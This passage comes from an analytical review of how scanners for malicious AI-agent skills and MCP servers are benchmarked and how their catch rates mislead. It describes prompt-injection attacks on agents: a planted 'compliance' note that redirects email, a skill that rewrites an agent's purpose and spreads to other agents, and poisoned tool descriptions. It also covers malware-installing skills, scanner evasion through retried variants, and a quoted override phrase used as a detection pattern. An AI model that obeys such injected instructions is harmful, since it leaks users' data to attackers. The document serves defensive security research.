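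Wang and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. Malicious skills outnumber benign ones in the training data by about four to one, which might lead a classifier to flag too many skills. Cutting both classes to the same size lowered the false-alarm rate from 62.4% to 43.3%, still far above the random split's rate. Some constructed attacks contain traces of the program that generated them, such as markers around the original skill's text. Removing seven kinds of these traces left the false-alarm rate unchanged at 62.4%.

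The catch rate may have held steady partly because of a lucky choice of sources. SkillHarm supplied 728 of the 839 malicious test skills, and 42% of its distinct skills belong to families that also appear in SkillSafetyBench, which was available for training. Many of the "unseen" attacks may therefore have closely resembled attacks in the training data. Wang and colleagues also held out single sources, and the catch rate fell to 85% on SkillTrustBench and 67% on AgentTrap, where the classifier also flagged 93% of the benign skills.

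These tests cannot isolate the effect of an unfamiliar source either. The benign skills in the source-disjoint test come only from ATR and SkillFortifyBench, while SkillHarm has none. The sources also differ in how their makers collected, wrote and labelled the skills. The result shows that performance can fall sharply on new sources, but a different choice of sources would give a different number.

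### Three existing scanners on the held-out sources

Wang and colleagues also ran three existing scanners on the source-disjoint test. They didn't train or adjust these scanners on the benchmark:

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% |
| Text classifier, for comparison | 95.6% | 62.4% |

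The low catch rates come from test setups that differ from how most people would use these products. Each scanner received only the SKILL.md file, so it couldn't find an attack in a separate script. Wang and colleagues ran SkillSpector without its language model, and ran the Cisco scanner with an older version of one component than it calls for. They also counted only SkillSpector's most serious verdict as a flag. On the full benchmark, also counting its "caution" verdicts would have raised its catch rate from 3.3% to 15.1% and its false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 4.2%. The Cisco scanner caught 6.4% of attacks on the full benchmark, compared with 36% for its static version in Guo and colleagues' study.

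SkillFortify's results are the most informative because its own benchmark is one of the three held-out sources. Wang and colleagues used only the 180 skills in SkillFortifyBench that are in the Claude format. They report SkillFortify's rates with and without those skills, and the difference between the two gives its results at home and elsewhere:

| Test skills | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
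|---|---|---|
| SkillFortifyBench | 87 of 90 (97%) | 0 of 90 |
| SkillHarm and ATR's corpus | 125 of 749 (17%) | 272 of 455 (60%) |

The home result matches the 96.67% that Bhardwaj reports for Claude skills. Both studies counted a finding of at least medium severity as a flag, so a different threshold doesn't explain the gap. The missing scripts could account for some of the missed attacks, but they are unlikely to account for the false alarms, because without them the scanner had less content to flag.

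Wang and colleagues describe the gap as sensitivity to the overlap between scanner and benchmark, not as evidence of memorization. That caution is reasonable because shared ideas about what an attack looks like could produce the gap even if no test item influenced a rule. SkillHarm's attacks may also be hard to detect from SKILL.md alone, since the other two scanners missed almost all of them.

The false alarms have a simpler cause. Bhardwaj's generated benign skills were easy to recognize as safe, and he notes that skills from real installations, which routinely run programs and use the network, would be a harder test. ATR's corpus includes real published skills, and SkillFortify flagged most of the benign skills in that corpus.

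### What Agent Threat Rules catches on different test sets

ATR's documentation gives results for its rules on 19 sets of data. Most of them date from 23 May 2026, shortly after the project had moved to a preliminary release of version 3.0. Six of the results show how much the catch rate depends on the test set:

| Test set | Items | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreaks collected from the internet | 650 | 98.0% |
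| garak, all 23 families of attack | 3,475 | 38.5% |
| HackAPrompt | 4,780 | 66.0% |
| PINT | 850 | 63.2% |
| ATR's own test cases | 341 | 89.4% |
| ATR's skill corpus | 498 | 100% |

Garak is NVIDIA's open-source program for testing language models with prepared attacks. Jailbreaks are prompts that try to make a model ignore its safety rules. ATR's headline figure is 98.0%, although the summary at the top of the Socket page still has 97.1%. If the 3,475 attacks include the 650 jailbreaks, the rules catch only about a quarter of the others.

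The gap could be due to overfitting, but it could also arise because the wider set includes attacks hidden in unusual encodings and characters, which ATR's developers chose not to target with these rules. A user may reasonably want separate results for the attacks a product is supposed to catch and the ones it isn't. But someone who sees only "98% on garak" is likely to assume the figure covers all of garak.

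To judge whether the rules are fitted to these test sets, a reader would need to know which sets the developers had studied when they wrote the rules. An older ATR page describes its external benchmarks as ones "we've never seen before", but the later documentation lists both garak and PINT among the work that ATR's design draws on. Both statements could be true if the developers borrowed ideas from these projects without looking at the test items, or if they wrote the first rules before seeing either project. A record of which test sets influenced each rule would settle the question.

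Wang and colleagues report that the skills corpus has 466 benign skills and only 32 malicious ones, so ATR's perfect score is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 89%. ATR's reported precision of 97% implies one false alarm, compared with 272 for SkillFortify and 293 for the text classifier on almost the same benign skills. But ATR built this corpus, and Wang and colleagues didn't test its rules on the other sources, so their study doesn't show whether the rules would do as well there.

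Cisco's scanner may also have had some indirect exposure to ATR's corpus. Cisco added the full set of ATR rules to its skill scanner in April 2026, so any later version tested on ATR's corpus would be using rules from the group that made the test.

The table in ATR's documentation also lists a precision of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0% for many of the test sets. These figures are uninformative for the sets that contain only attacks, where the false-alarm rate is undefined and the project records it as zero.

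### Holding out more than the test items

Developers who build both a detector and its test can reduce the overlap. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tests agents that use business services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In its 215 scenarios across 24 services, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or a customer record. Dingeto and Leeney also trained a detector, AgentRedGuard, on data from the benchmark. It checks what a service returns before the agent reads it, and blocks anything that looks like an attack.

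In one scenario, a user asks an agent to update a customer's record in Salesforce and email a summary to the account owner. An attacker has added a note to the record claiming that summaries must now go to a "compliance" address. Without the guard, the agent sends the summary to the attacker. The guard keeps the note from reaching the agent, so the summary goes to the account owner.

A language model writes new attack text for every run, so the guard can't succeed by memorising a fixed list of attacks. Dingeto and Leeney also withheld several kinds of material from training:

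- They left out four services entirely: Slack, Linear, Salesforce and a calendar.
- They trained three more versions of the guard, each without one of the three types of attack that had worked on the agents they tested.
- They trained the guard only on attacks written by two of Anthropic's models, and kept attacks written by models from OpenAI and Google for the test.

They report that the guard's performance carried over to the withheld services, attack types and attackers. Overall, the guard lowered the attack success rate by 75 to 77 percentage points on three agents. Its false-alarm rate was 0.0% on what they call real benign data and 0.2% on synthetic data.

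This is much better evidence than a score on the training scenarios, because it tests several kinds of unfamiliarity separately. It only partly addresses the worry about overfitting, though, because the withheld attacks come from the same system. Dingeto and Leeney designed all the scenarios and used the same process to tell each model what kind of attack to write. They chose a small classifier for the guard because the attacks share surface features, such as audit-log labels, official-sounding company domains and notices about governance. They treat these features as typical of this kind of attack, but the features could also be typical of how language models respond to this particular assignment. In that case, a human attacker who wrote a short, ordinary email might get past the guard.

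False alarms are the other open question, as they were for the text classifier on MaliciousSkillBench. The benign part of AgentRedGuard's training data came from runs of the benchmark's simulated services and from synthetic examples. In a real company, genuine emails and customer records also contain audit notices, changes of address and compliance footers. The guard would have to let those through while blocking attacks that imitate them.

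## How real attacks differ from the attacks in the corpora

A scanner's overall catch rate is the average of its catch rates on different types of attack, weighted by each type's share of the corpus. On MalSkillBench, for example, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard catches 99.2% of code injections and 74.8% of prompt injections. If 80% of attacks were code injections and 20% were prompt injections, its overall rate would be 0.8 × 99.2% + 0.2 × 74.8%, or 94.3%. Reversing the shares would lower the same scanner's rate to 79.7%.

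The mix can also change which scanner comes out ahead. This table applies the same calculation to four of the configurations that Guo and colleagues tested:

| Scanner | Code injection | Prompt injection | 80/20 mix | 20/80 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry (full) | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 94.3% | 79.7% |
| Cisco (with language model) | 96.5% | 83.1% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
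| Cisco (static) | 46.9% | 18.7% | 41.3% | 24.3% |

AI-Infra-Guard has a higher catch rate than the language-model version of Cisco's scanner only if code injections make up more than about 75% of the attacks. Sentry's rate barely changes with the mix, because it catches both types almost equally well.

The calculation assumes that a scanner's catch rate within each type stays the same across sets of attacks, but AI-Infra-Guard's does not. Its rates by type appear to cover only the generated skills, because the misses they imply, plus the misses on wild skills, add up to the scanner's total of 527. Most of the 703 wild skills are code injections, so by those rates AI-Infra-Guard should catch nearly all of them, but it catches only 74.0%. Guo and colleagues think this is because a wild skill is sometimes just a short file and the name of a fake package, which leaves the language model little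 to reason about. "Code injection" is evidently too broad a category to have a single catch rate, so reweighting a benchmark to match real attacks requires more detail about those attacks.

### What the wild skills do

In 607 of the 703 wild skills (86.3%), the attack relies on a fake prerequisite, a harmful program that the skill tells the user or agent to install first, as google-workspace does. The wild skills are much less varied than the ones that Guo and colleagues generated:

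| Behaviour | Wild skills (703) | Generated skills (3,214) |
|---|---|---|
| Installing malware | 609 (86.6%) | 220 (6.8%) |
| Stealing data or credentials, running remote code, gaining extra privileges | 73 (10.4%) | 1,048 (32.6%) |
| Surviving restarts, reverse shells, ransomware, resource abuse | at most 9 (1.3%) | 1,006 (31.3%) |
| Attacking the agent's own reasoning | 12 (1.7%) | 940 (29.2%) |

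Two accounts published 569 of the wild skills, or 81%. Searching by account explains part of this concentration, but whatever its cause, it makes the wild catch rates less certain than 703 cases would suggest. If a scanner always gave the same verdict on skills from the same account, the whole set would be worth no more than about three independent attacks. (Verdicts probably vary within an account, so the real number is likely higher.)

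The twelve attacks on the agent's reasoning have no counterpart in older malware. One skill, moltbookagent, rewrites the agent's statement of purpose and directs the agent to collect other agents' instructions and spread to them. Another directs the agent to run a list of commands without explaining what it is doing.

The true share of attacks like these may be higher than 1.7%. If human reviewers and marketplaces find them as hard to spot as scanners do, any collection of attacks found in the wild will underrepresent them.

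### Why VirusTotal gains 66 points

Guo and colleagues also scored the scanners on the wild skills alone. The last column below follows from the other two:

| Scanner | All 3,944 malicious skills | The 703 wild skills | The other 3,241 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco (with language model) | 92.7% | 98.2% | about 92% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | about 7% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | about 18% |
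| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | about 89% |

VirusTotal's catch rate rises by 66 points from the generated skills to the wild ones because most wild skills install malware, and it catches 99.3% of those. Only 7% of the generated skills install malware. VirusTotal does much worse on the other common behaviours, catching 16.7% of the skills that steal data, 9.1% of those that steal credentials and 6.7% of those that gain extra privileges. About 605 of its 618 catches in the wild set are malware installers.

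Snyk's scanner does better on the wild skills for a similar reason: it inspects declared dependencies and installation steps, where the fake prerequisites appear. The static versions of Cisco's and Sentry's scanners do worse. Their rules cover many ways of inserting an attack, and the wild skills rarely use most of them.

Guo and colleagues' breakdown by behaviour implies that Sentry's full scanner caught at least 648 of the 703 wild skills, or 92%. This contradicts their claim that Cisco's scanner and VirusTotal led on those skills. VirusTotal was therefore third at best, which is still a big change from ninth of 12 on the full benchmark.

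VirusTotal may also have scored higher on the wild skills because the researchers found them through public reports, which gave antivirus companies a chance to study the same attacks before the test. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report from a Chinese antivirus company's research team, gives the skills from one large campaign their own malware name. Someone who installed one of these skills on the day it appeared may have had much less protection than the 87.9% rate suggests.

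Guo and colleagues think that scores based only on attacks found in the wild are misleading, because a scanner can score well just by catching whichever attack is popular. They want a benchmark to cover the whole range of possible attacks. That's a good reason to include generated skills, which can expose a weakness before anyone exploits it. VirusTotal's results on wild attacks, for example, give little sign that it misses almost everything else.

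But covering every type of attack about equally is also a choice of weights, and real attackers need not follow it. Ransomware makes up about 7% of the generated skills because the researchers' classification includes it. A marketplace facing hundreds of fake prerequisites has good reason to care more about the score on attacks found in the wild, especially for a scanner that raised only four false alarms on 4,000 benign skills.

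The wild set contains attacks that some attackers carried out and defenders found, while the generated set covers what attackers might do. Estimating a scanner's catch rate on next year's attacks would require knowing next year's mix of attack types and how well the scanner handles the new attacks within each type. Neither set contains that information, and averaging the two would only produce a third arbitrary mix.

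### Poisoned tool descriptions in public registries

The gap between constructed and real attacks is even wider for poisoned tool descriptions. Researchers have constructed many, including the 1,312 cases in MCPTox, but *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports finding very few in public registries.

They collected 67,057 servers from six registries and checked the tool descriptions of servers from four of them. Their program extracted about 31,000 tools from these four, including some duplicates, because different registries can list the same server. It flagged 18 servers for suspicious descriptions: nine on MCP Store, six on mcp.so, two on MCP Market and one on Pulse MCP.

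Most of the 18 were demonstrations of the attack, such as a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. Of the six on mcp.so, four were demonstrations. The other two were exposed to what Li and Gao call tool confusion, where the agent's software runs a different tool from the one the model chose. One was an email server. The description of its listing tool included a block, marked as important, with an instruction to use a second tool to mark an email as handled. The format resembles Invariant Labs' poisoned "add" tool, but the instruction seems to be a legitimate part of the workflow, so the description would make a good benign control.

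Li and Gao report no confirmed criminal attacks among the 18. The registries may still have contained some, because the program searched for only two signs: phrases similar to "ignore previous instruction" and labels designed to attract the model's attention. A poisoned description in ordinary language would pass both checks. The program also couldn't extract tools that a server registers in a loop, and the researchers don't estimate how many poisoned descriptions it missed.

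The same study found 833 servers with exploitable weaknesses in their code, about 46 times as many as had suspicious descriptions. A manual check of 41 of the 833 found four false positives. On this evidence, someone who installs a server from a public registry is much more likely to get careless code than a poisoned description. A corpus of poisoned descriptions is still useful for testing defences against an attack that researchers have shown to work, but a scanner's high catch rate on it is weak evidence that the scanner would catch the problems present in these registries.

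### The ClawHub campaign of 2026

In early February 2026, Koi Security (2026) reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills on ClawHub, which distributes skills for the AI agent OpenClaw, were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. ClawHub let anyone upload skills by default (The Hacker News, 2026). Koi sells protection against such software. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and a researcher, Oren Yomtov, checked every finding.

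Other counts differ because the marketplace was growing quickly and the investigators looked at different times. By 16 February, Koi Security had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. Antiy CERT counted at least 1,184. In a report cited by Unit 42, the security company Bitdefender found that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks were malicious. Koi's first count was 12% of the marketplace, far above the 1% prevalence assumed in the earlier marketplace calculations. At 12%, the precision of Sentry's full scanner would be about 36% instead of 4%, if its benchmark rates held.

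The skills in the campaign offered popular features, such as YouTube video summaries or cryptocurrency wallet alerts, and came with professional-looking documentation. The prerequisites section included an instruction to install a helper program from another site. On Macs, this led to well-known malware that steals passwords, browser data, private keys and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. The google-workspace skill calls for a helper with the same name, so it probably belongs to the same campaign.

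The attackers varied the names and topics much more than the attack itself. Koi's list includes dozens of skills whose names differ only in five random characters at the end. According to security researcher Paul McCarty, quoted in The Hacker News, all the skills in the campaign used the same control server. A rule that matched the server's address or the standard wording could therefore catch a large part of the campaign, but could stop working as soon as the attackers changed what it matched. For measuring a catch rate, the 335 skills provide little more information than a handful of independent cases would.

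A static corpus that includes the skill used in this attack also includes its request to install a helper program, and MalSkillBench has hundreds of examples of such requests. But the request is malicious only because of the program it links to, which isn't in the skill's folder. A corpus builder could save a copy of the program and serve it to each scanner during the test. Otherwise, a scanner that follows the link months later may find nothing there, and a scanner that doesn't follow it has to judge the request by its wording, which can look much like a legitimate skill's.

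A sandbox can miss part of the attack too. Some of the instructions were meant for the human user, who was supposed to copy a command and run it. If a test records only what the agent does, and the agent leaves that step to the user, no malware runs and the skill looks harmless.

The six malicious skills outside the main campaign were more varied. Three asked users to install a fake authentication tool, much as the campaign did. Two hid a backdoor in the middle of working code. One posed as a weather tool while sending the agent's stored credentials to webhook.site, which also appears in one of OASB's test scenarios. These last three skills contain the malicious code in their own files, so a static corpus can test for it directly.

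An average catch rate could easily obscure misses among these few skills. VirusTotal caught only three of the 33 credential-stealing skills in MalSkillBench that were found in the wild, so a marketplace that relied on it might have stopped almost all of the main campaign and still let the weather tool through. VirusTotal's catch rate on Koi's 341 skills would have been close to 100% whether or not it caught that tool.

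### An email server that turned malicious

The second incident involved postmark-mcp, an MCP server on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. It let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. According to Koi Security, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September 2025 and reports that researchers described postmark-mcp as the first malicious MCP server found in the wild.

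Someone other than Postmark made the package by copying the company's real server from its public code repository, then published it on npm under the same name. Postmark says it had never released its server there.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, says that the developer first uploaded the postmark-mcp package on 15 September, two days before the malicious version. If so, the clean releases all came out within two days, and the version history made the package look more established than it was. Koi Security instead presents the case as an example of a trusted tool that goes bad after developers have come to rely on it, perhaps for months.

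A static corpus can contain version 1.0.16, including the malicious line. Labelling it would be easy, since OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software security problems, lists the package as malicious from that version on. The attack could still be hard to detect. Many email programs let users send hidden copies, so a scanner would have to detect that the recipient is a fixed outside address that the user never chose. Koi Security says nothing else changed in the new version, so a scanner that read only tool descriptions would have received the same text before and after.

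A better corpus would pair it with version 1.0.15, labelled benign, just as the Skill-Inject test pairs each attack with its unmodified host.

Even that pair doesn't capture the decisive fact that an installed package changed. A scanner that passed version 1.0.15 was correct, but a user who then updated without another scan would still have had their email stolen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scanner catches 95% of the malicious versions it scans, but only 60% of installations trigger a new scan after an update. The scanner then protects 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%, of the users who update, but a corpus measures only the 95% catch rate.

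Single-item tests can also make a scanner look worse than it is in use. Koi Security says its own system flagged postmark-mcp because the package's behaviour changed between versions. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but the method is sensible. A test with only version 1.0.16 would give such a scanner nothing to compare it with.

Catching the new version also doesn't protect people who have already installed it. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but installed copies kept working and sending out email.

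### What a test of single items leaves out

A harmful update can reach users without their installing anything. Li and Gao studied four programs that connect to MCP servers, including Cursor and Claude Desktop. These programs fetch the current tool names and descriptions again when they restart, or after certain changes to their settings, so new text can reach the model. A server can also come under someone else's control. Li and Gao found 304 renamed GitHub accounts whose old names anyone could register. Registries still linked to servers under those names, so whoever registered one could take over the server behind the link.

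The corpora only partly cover content that a skill fetches while it runs. Two of MalSkillBench's three strategies for mixed attacks involve a download or fetched content. The static version of Cisco's scanner catches 77.3% and 71.6% of the attacks that use these strategies, about twice its overall rate of 35.6%. Guo and colleagues attribute the better results to the visible chain of steps from the download to its execution, which a rule can match. In those tests, though, the downloaded content stays the same. One of their wild skills, project-init, sets up the agent so that every later session fetches and runs code from the attacker, even if the user never uses the skill again. The attacker can replace that code at any time, so a copy of the skill's folder doesn't show what code later sessions will run.

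Some harm appears only when a user combines tools. In one of Li and Gao's experiments, two servers each offered a tool called "send_email". The model chose one of them, but Cursor ran the other. This can happen even if neither server contains malicious code, and it could send a private message to the wrong service. A malicious server's tool description can also influence how the model uses another server's tools. For example, MCPTox's poisoned descriptions redirect email that a legitimate tool sends.

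A corpus with one label per server can't represent a problem that arises only when two servers are used together. Labelling every pair soon becomes impractical, because twenty servers make 190 pairs and the 67,057 servers in the registry study make over two billion. A corpus builder can choose a few pairs that are likely to interact badly, but then the catch rate depends on that choice.

Similar names are another problem that a server's own files don't reveal. On npm, Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differ only in additions such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Most of these may be independent and honest projects, so a scanner can't treat a similar name as proof of an attack. It also needs data on who published the package and whether the company in the name was involved, which a corpus of only code and descriptions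 doesn't include. For postmark-mcp, this data would have provided the earliest warning available, since the impersonation began with the first clean release.

Servers that run on someone else's computer may also differ from their published code. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, argues that deployed servers can differ substantially from their registry entries because the operator may be running another version, may have put other software around the server, or may have changed its settings. Padilla doesn't measure how often this happens. A scanner's catch rate could therefore be accurate for published code but unknown for the servers that people connect to.

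Padilla found that 41.6% of the 464 deployed servers confirmed in one round of tests in July 2026 were gone by the next round, about three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers deploy servers quickly and without security review, but many of the servers could equally have been short-lived experiments that nobody else used. Either way, a list of scan results for public servers would be out of date within days.

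### Attackers who can try again

The attacks in a corpus are fixed, but real attackers can change an attack that a scanner catches. Many scanners are free to download, so attackers can test their attacks before publishing them.

Attackers are much more likely to get past a scanner if they can try more than once. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of new attacks, and an attacker prepares several versions of one attack, each with an independent 10% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, with ten versions, and over 99% with 50. Even if the scanner caught 98.4% of attacks, as Sentry's full scanner did on MalSkillBench, the chance that at least one of 50 versions got through would be 55%.

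Real versions of an attack aren't independent. If a scanner recognises a step the attack requires, it may catch all 50. But an attacker who learns from each failure could succeed sooner than the calculation predicts. The corpus catch rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it measures only how often a scanner catches attacks that nobody has adjusted to evade it.

*The sorry state of skill distribution*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in June 2026, reports that malicious skills passed several marketplace scanners. This result can't be turned into a catch rate because the testers designed the skills to get through, but it shows that a determined attacker could have done the same.

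Many real attackers have made less effort. Most of the ClawHub campaign was near-copies under different names, and the postmark-mcp attack was a single line of readable code. A scanner's performance on fixed attacks may, for a while, be a reasonable guide to how well it catches attackers like these. But the ClawHub attackers had already taken some account of scanners. Koi Security says they put their Windows program in a password-protected archive because automated antivirus checks can't look inside one.

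An attacker who knows how often a scanner catches each type of attack can also choose the type it catches least often. AI-Infra-Guard catches 86.6% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench, but only 35.8% of those that insert false or biased content into the agent's answers. The second figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to promote a product or spread a false claim through an agent. A thief who wants the contents of a cryptocurrency wallet has less choice, because the attack has to reach the wallet and send something out.

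## What scanner verdicts on live marketplaces can and cannot confirm

Testing a scanner on a live marketplace avoids some problems of a constructed corpus, because the skills are the ones people install and attacks occur among them at their natural rate. But nobody knows which skills are malicious, so researchers can measure the share of all skills the scanner flags (its flag rate) but not its catch rate.

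The flag rate counts both caught attacks and false alarms. Suppose a scanner flags 10% of a marketplace where 1% of skills are malicious. The scanner could be catching every attack with a false-alarm rate of 9.1%, or none with a rate of 10.1%.

The flag rate also depends on what counts as a flag. Yang, Ying and colleagues collected SkillSpector's reports on 84,560 ClawHub skills. SkillSpector reported at least one finding rated low or above for 91.4% of them, and at least one rated high or above for 50.4%. It recommended against installing 45.8%.

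### Reviews of flagged skills

Researchers often have people check the skills that a scanner flags. Snyk's count of 76 on ClawHub came from such a review, according to *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026). The researchers counted copies separately and didn't have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) narrowed 98,380 skills to 4,287 candidates and confirmed 157 of them as malicious. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, a detector scanned about 134,000 skills and reviewers checked 359 that it flagged.

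These reviews can estimate precision, but they can't produce a catch rate because they leave out the attacks that the first scan missed.

A marketplace's removal of a reported skill can be weak evidence that the skill was labeled accurately, because the marketplace may have removed it as a precaution. *Do Not Mention This to the User* treats the removal of all 157 skills the researchers reported as independent evidence that the labels were accurate, but Yang, Ying and colleagues confirmed only 95 of the 157 when they reread them.

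### Three scanners on 67,453 skills

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares VirusTotal, ClawHub's own static rules and SkillSpector on the latest public versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills, as of 31 May 2026. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation, whose registry is ClawHub, and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. They count a skill as flagged if a scanner labels it suspicious or malicious.

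| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31,853 | 47.22% |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 | 39.33% |
| VirusTotal only | 1,821 | 2.70% |
| Static rules only | 805 | 1.19% |
| SkillSpector and static rules | 3,043 | 4.51% |
| SkillSpector and VirusTotal | 2,818 | 4.18% |
| VirusTotal and static rules | 118 | 0.17% |
| All three | 468 | 0.69% |

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, and for 81.9% of those, only one did.

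Simple agreement is a poor way to compare scanners that rarely flag anything. Suppose two scanners each flag 10 of 100 skills, choosing at random. On average, they will both flag one skill and both pass 81, so they will agree on 82% of the skills without either having detected anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two scanners both flag four skills and both pass 84, they agree on 88% of the skills. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, which is a third of the way from chance agreement (0) to perfect agreement (1).

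VirusTotal and the static rules agree on 87.4% of the ClawHub skills, but scanners flagging at random at the same rates would agree on 86.7%. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only 0.054. Kappa is 0.045 for VirusTotal and SkillSpector, and 0.082 for SkillSpector and the static rules.

These values are low partly because SkillSpector flags 48.7% of all skills, compared with 7.7% for VirusTotal and 6.6% for the static rules. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, their kappa would have been only about 0.16. The flag rates also affect the 81.9% figure, since three scanners flagging at random at these rates would have produced about 87%.

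The scanners' flags overlap more than chance predicts. SkillSpector flags 79% of the skills that the static rules flag and 63% of those that VirusTotal flags, compared with 49% of skills in general. All three flag the same 468 skills, compared with about 167 expected by chance. The scanners probably respond to some of the same features, but a flag from one is a poor predictor of flags from the others.

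### The registry's verdict and circular labels

ClawHub also gives each skill a final verdict through ClawScan, an automated review that runs almost entirely on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Koc and colleagues compare the scanners' flags with these verdicts:

| ClawHub verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flags | Static rules flag | SkillSpector flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% |
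| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% |

The last row looks like a set of catch rates. Koc and colleagues say the gap between VirusTotal and SkillSpector arises because VirusTotal checks the files for known malware, while SkillSpector checks for risky instructions and permissions.

But the comparison is circular because, according to OpenClaw, the agent that issues the verdict first receives the output of all three scanners. Suppose a marketplace has 100 malicious skills and a scanner catches 40. If the agent accepts those 40 flags and finds 10 more malicious skills itself, the scanner's catch rate measured against the agent's 50 malicious labels is 80%, even though its true catch rate is 40%.

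ClawScan's verdicts often differ from VirusTotal's. Of the 5,225 skills that VirusTotal flagged, ClawScan labelled 150 malicious, 3,228 suspicious and 1,847 clean. It also labelled 50 skills malicious that none of the scanners had flagged. But a skill was about 32 times as likely to get a malicious verdict if VirusTotal had flagged it. This could be because VirusTotal was right or because ClawScan relied on its output, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Running ClawScan again without VirusTotal's output would show how much the verdicts depend on it, but not whether they are correct.

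Another bias could make VirusTotal look worse. OpenClaw says it used VirusTotal to flag skills containing known malware and ban their publishers automatically. A snapshot of the skills still public would leave out attacks that VirusTotal had already helped remove.

SkillSpector's 6.8% is suspiciously low. It flagged 14 of the 206 skills, while random flagging at its overall rate would have caught about 100. A difference in specialty could explain a result no better than chance, but not easily one this far below it. Missing results might explain it, because SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills, and Koc and colleagues count those as not flagged. They also write that most of the malicious skills fall outside the scanner's "resolved semantic-advisory surface", which may mean that it never returned a result for them. If so, the 6.8% is a poor measure of how well SkillSpector detects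 attacks.

The malicious label also covers skills that don't attack the person who installs them. One skill with this verdict, pkiv/browse, openly promotes ways to get past CAPTCHAs and other bot checks. It would be reasonable for ClawHub to refuse to distribute it and for a scanner built to protect users to pass it.

Koc and colleagues call the verdicts a "silver standard" and ask people not to treat them as ground truth. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), a public tool for running skill scanners, nevertheless offers the dataset as a benchmark. OpenClaw also claims in the tool's documentation that the study found that combining scanners with a judge works better than any single scanner. The study can't support that claim because it measured agreement, not correctness.

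The labelling process has changed as well. ClawHub's *Security Audits* page listed VirusTotal among the inputs to the verdict, but a later version, OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, lists SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard instead. A scanner's score against the registry's labels could therefore change even if the scanner and the skills stayed the same. AI-Infra-Guard may also now have the advantage VirusTotal had.

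### Flag rates on two marketplaces

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared the marketplaces' own scan results with those of Cisco's scanner and a classifier they built on GPT-5.3:

| Scanner | Flag rate on ClawHub | Flag rate on Skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's scanner | 41.9% | – |
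| GPT-5.3 classifier | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | – |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| Gen Agent Trust Hub | – | 13.8% |
| Snyk | – | 7.7% |
| Socket | – | 3.8% |

The marketplaces' own scans flag 46.8% of ClawHub's skills as suspicious, about twice the 23.0% on Skills.sh. But Cisco's scanner flags nearly the same share of both, so much of the difference is probably due to the marketplaces using different scanners.

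The same scanner can also give very different flag rates on one marketplace. VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it scanned in this study, which dates from around March 2026, but only about 8% in the May snapshot. In the MalSkillBench test, it flagged 0.1% of popular ClawHub skills. The marketplace had grown a lot between the first two counts, and the three studies may not have counted the same results as flags. OpenClaw explains that VirusTotal's check on ClawHub also includes Code Insight, a language-model analysis, so a VirusTotal flag doesn't necessarily mean that an antivirus engine recognised malware.

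All five scanners available for Skills.sh had results for 27,111 skills. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 by exactly one, and only 33 by all five. The GPT-5.3 classifier flagged a third of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, but Cisco's scanner flagged only 10.2% of those the classifier flagged, because the classifier flagged about three times as many.

The marketplace looks even more dangerous when the count is by repository, the project folder in which developers publish one or more skills. On Skills.sh, 19% of skills were flagged by at least one marketplace scanner, but 46% of repositories contained a flagged skill. A repository with many skills has more chances to contain a false alarm.

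### Checking the surrounding repository

Holzbauer and colleagues then asked whether a skill's repository could explain why the skill looked suspicious. A skill that runs a deployment program may look alarming on its own but make sense in a project for deploying software.

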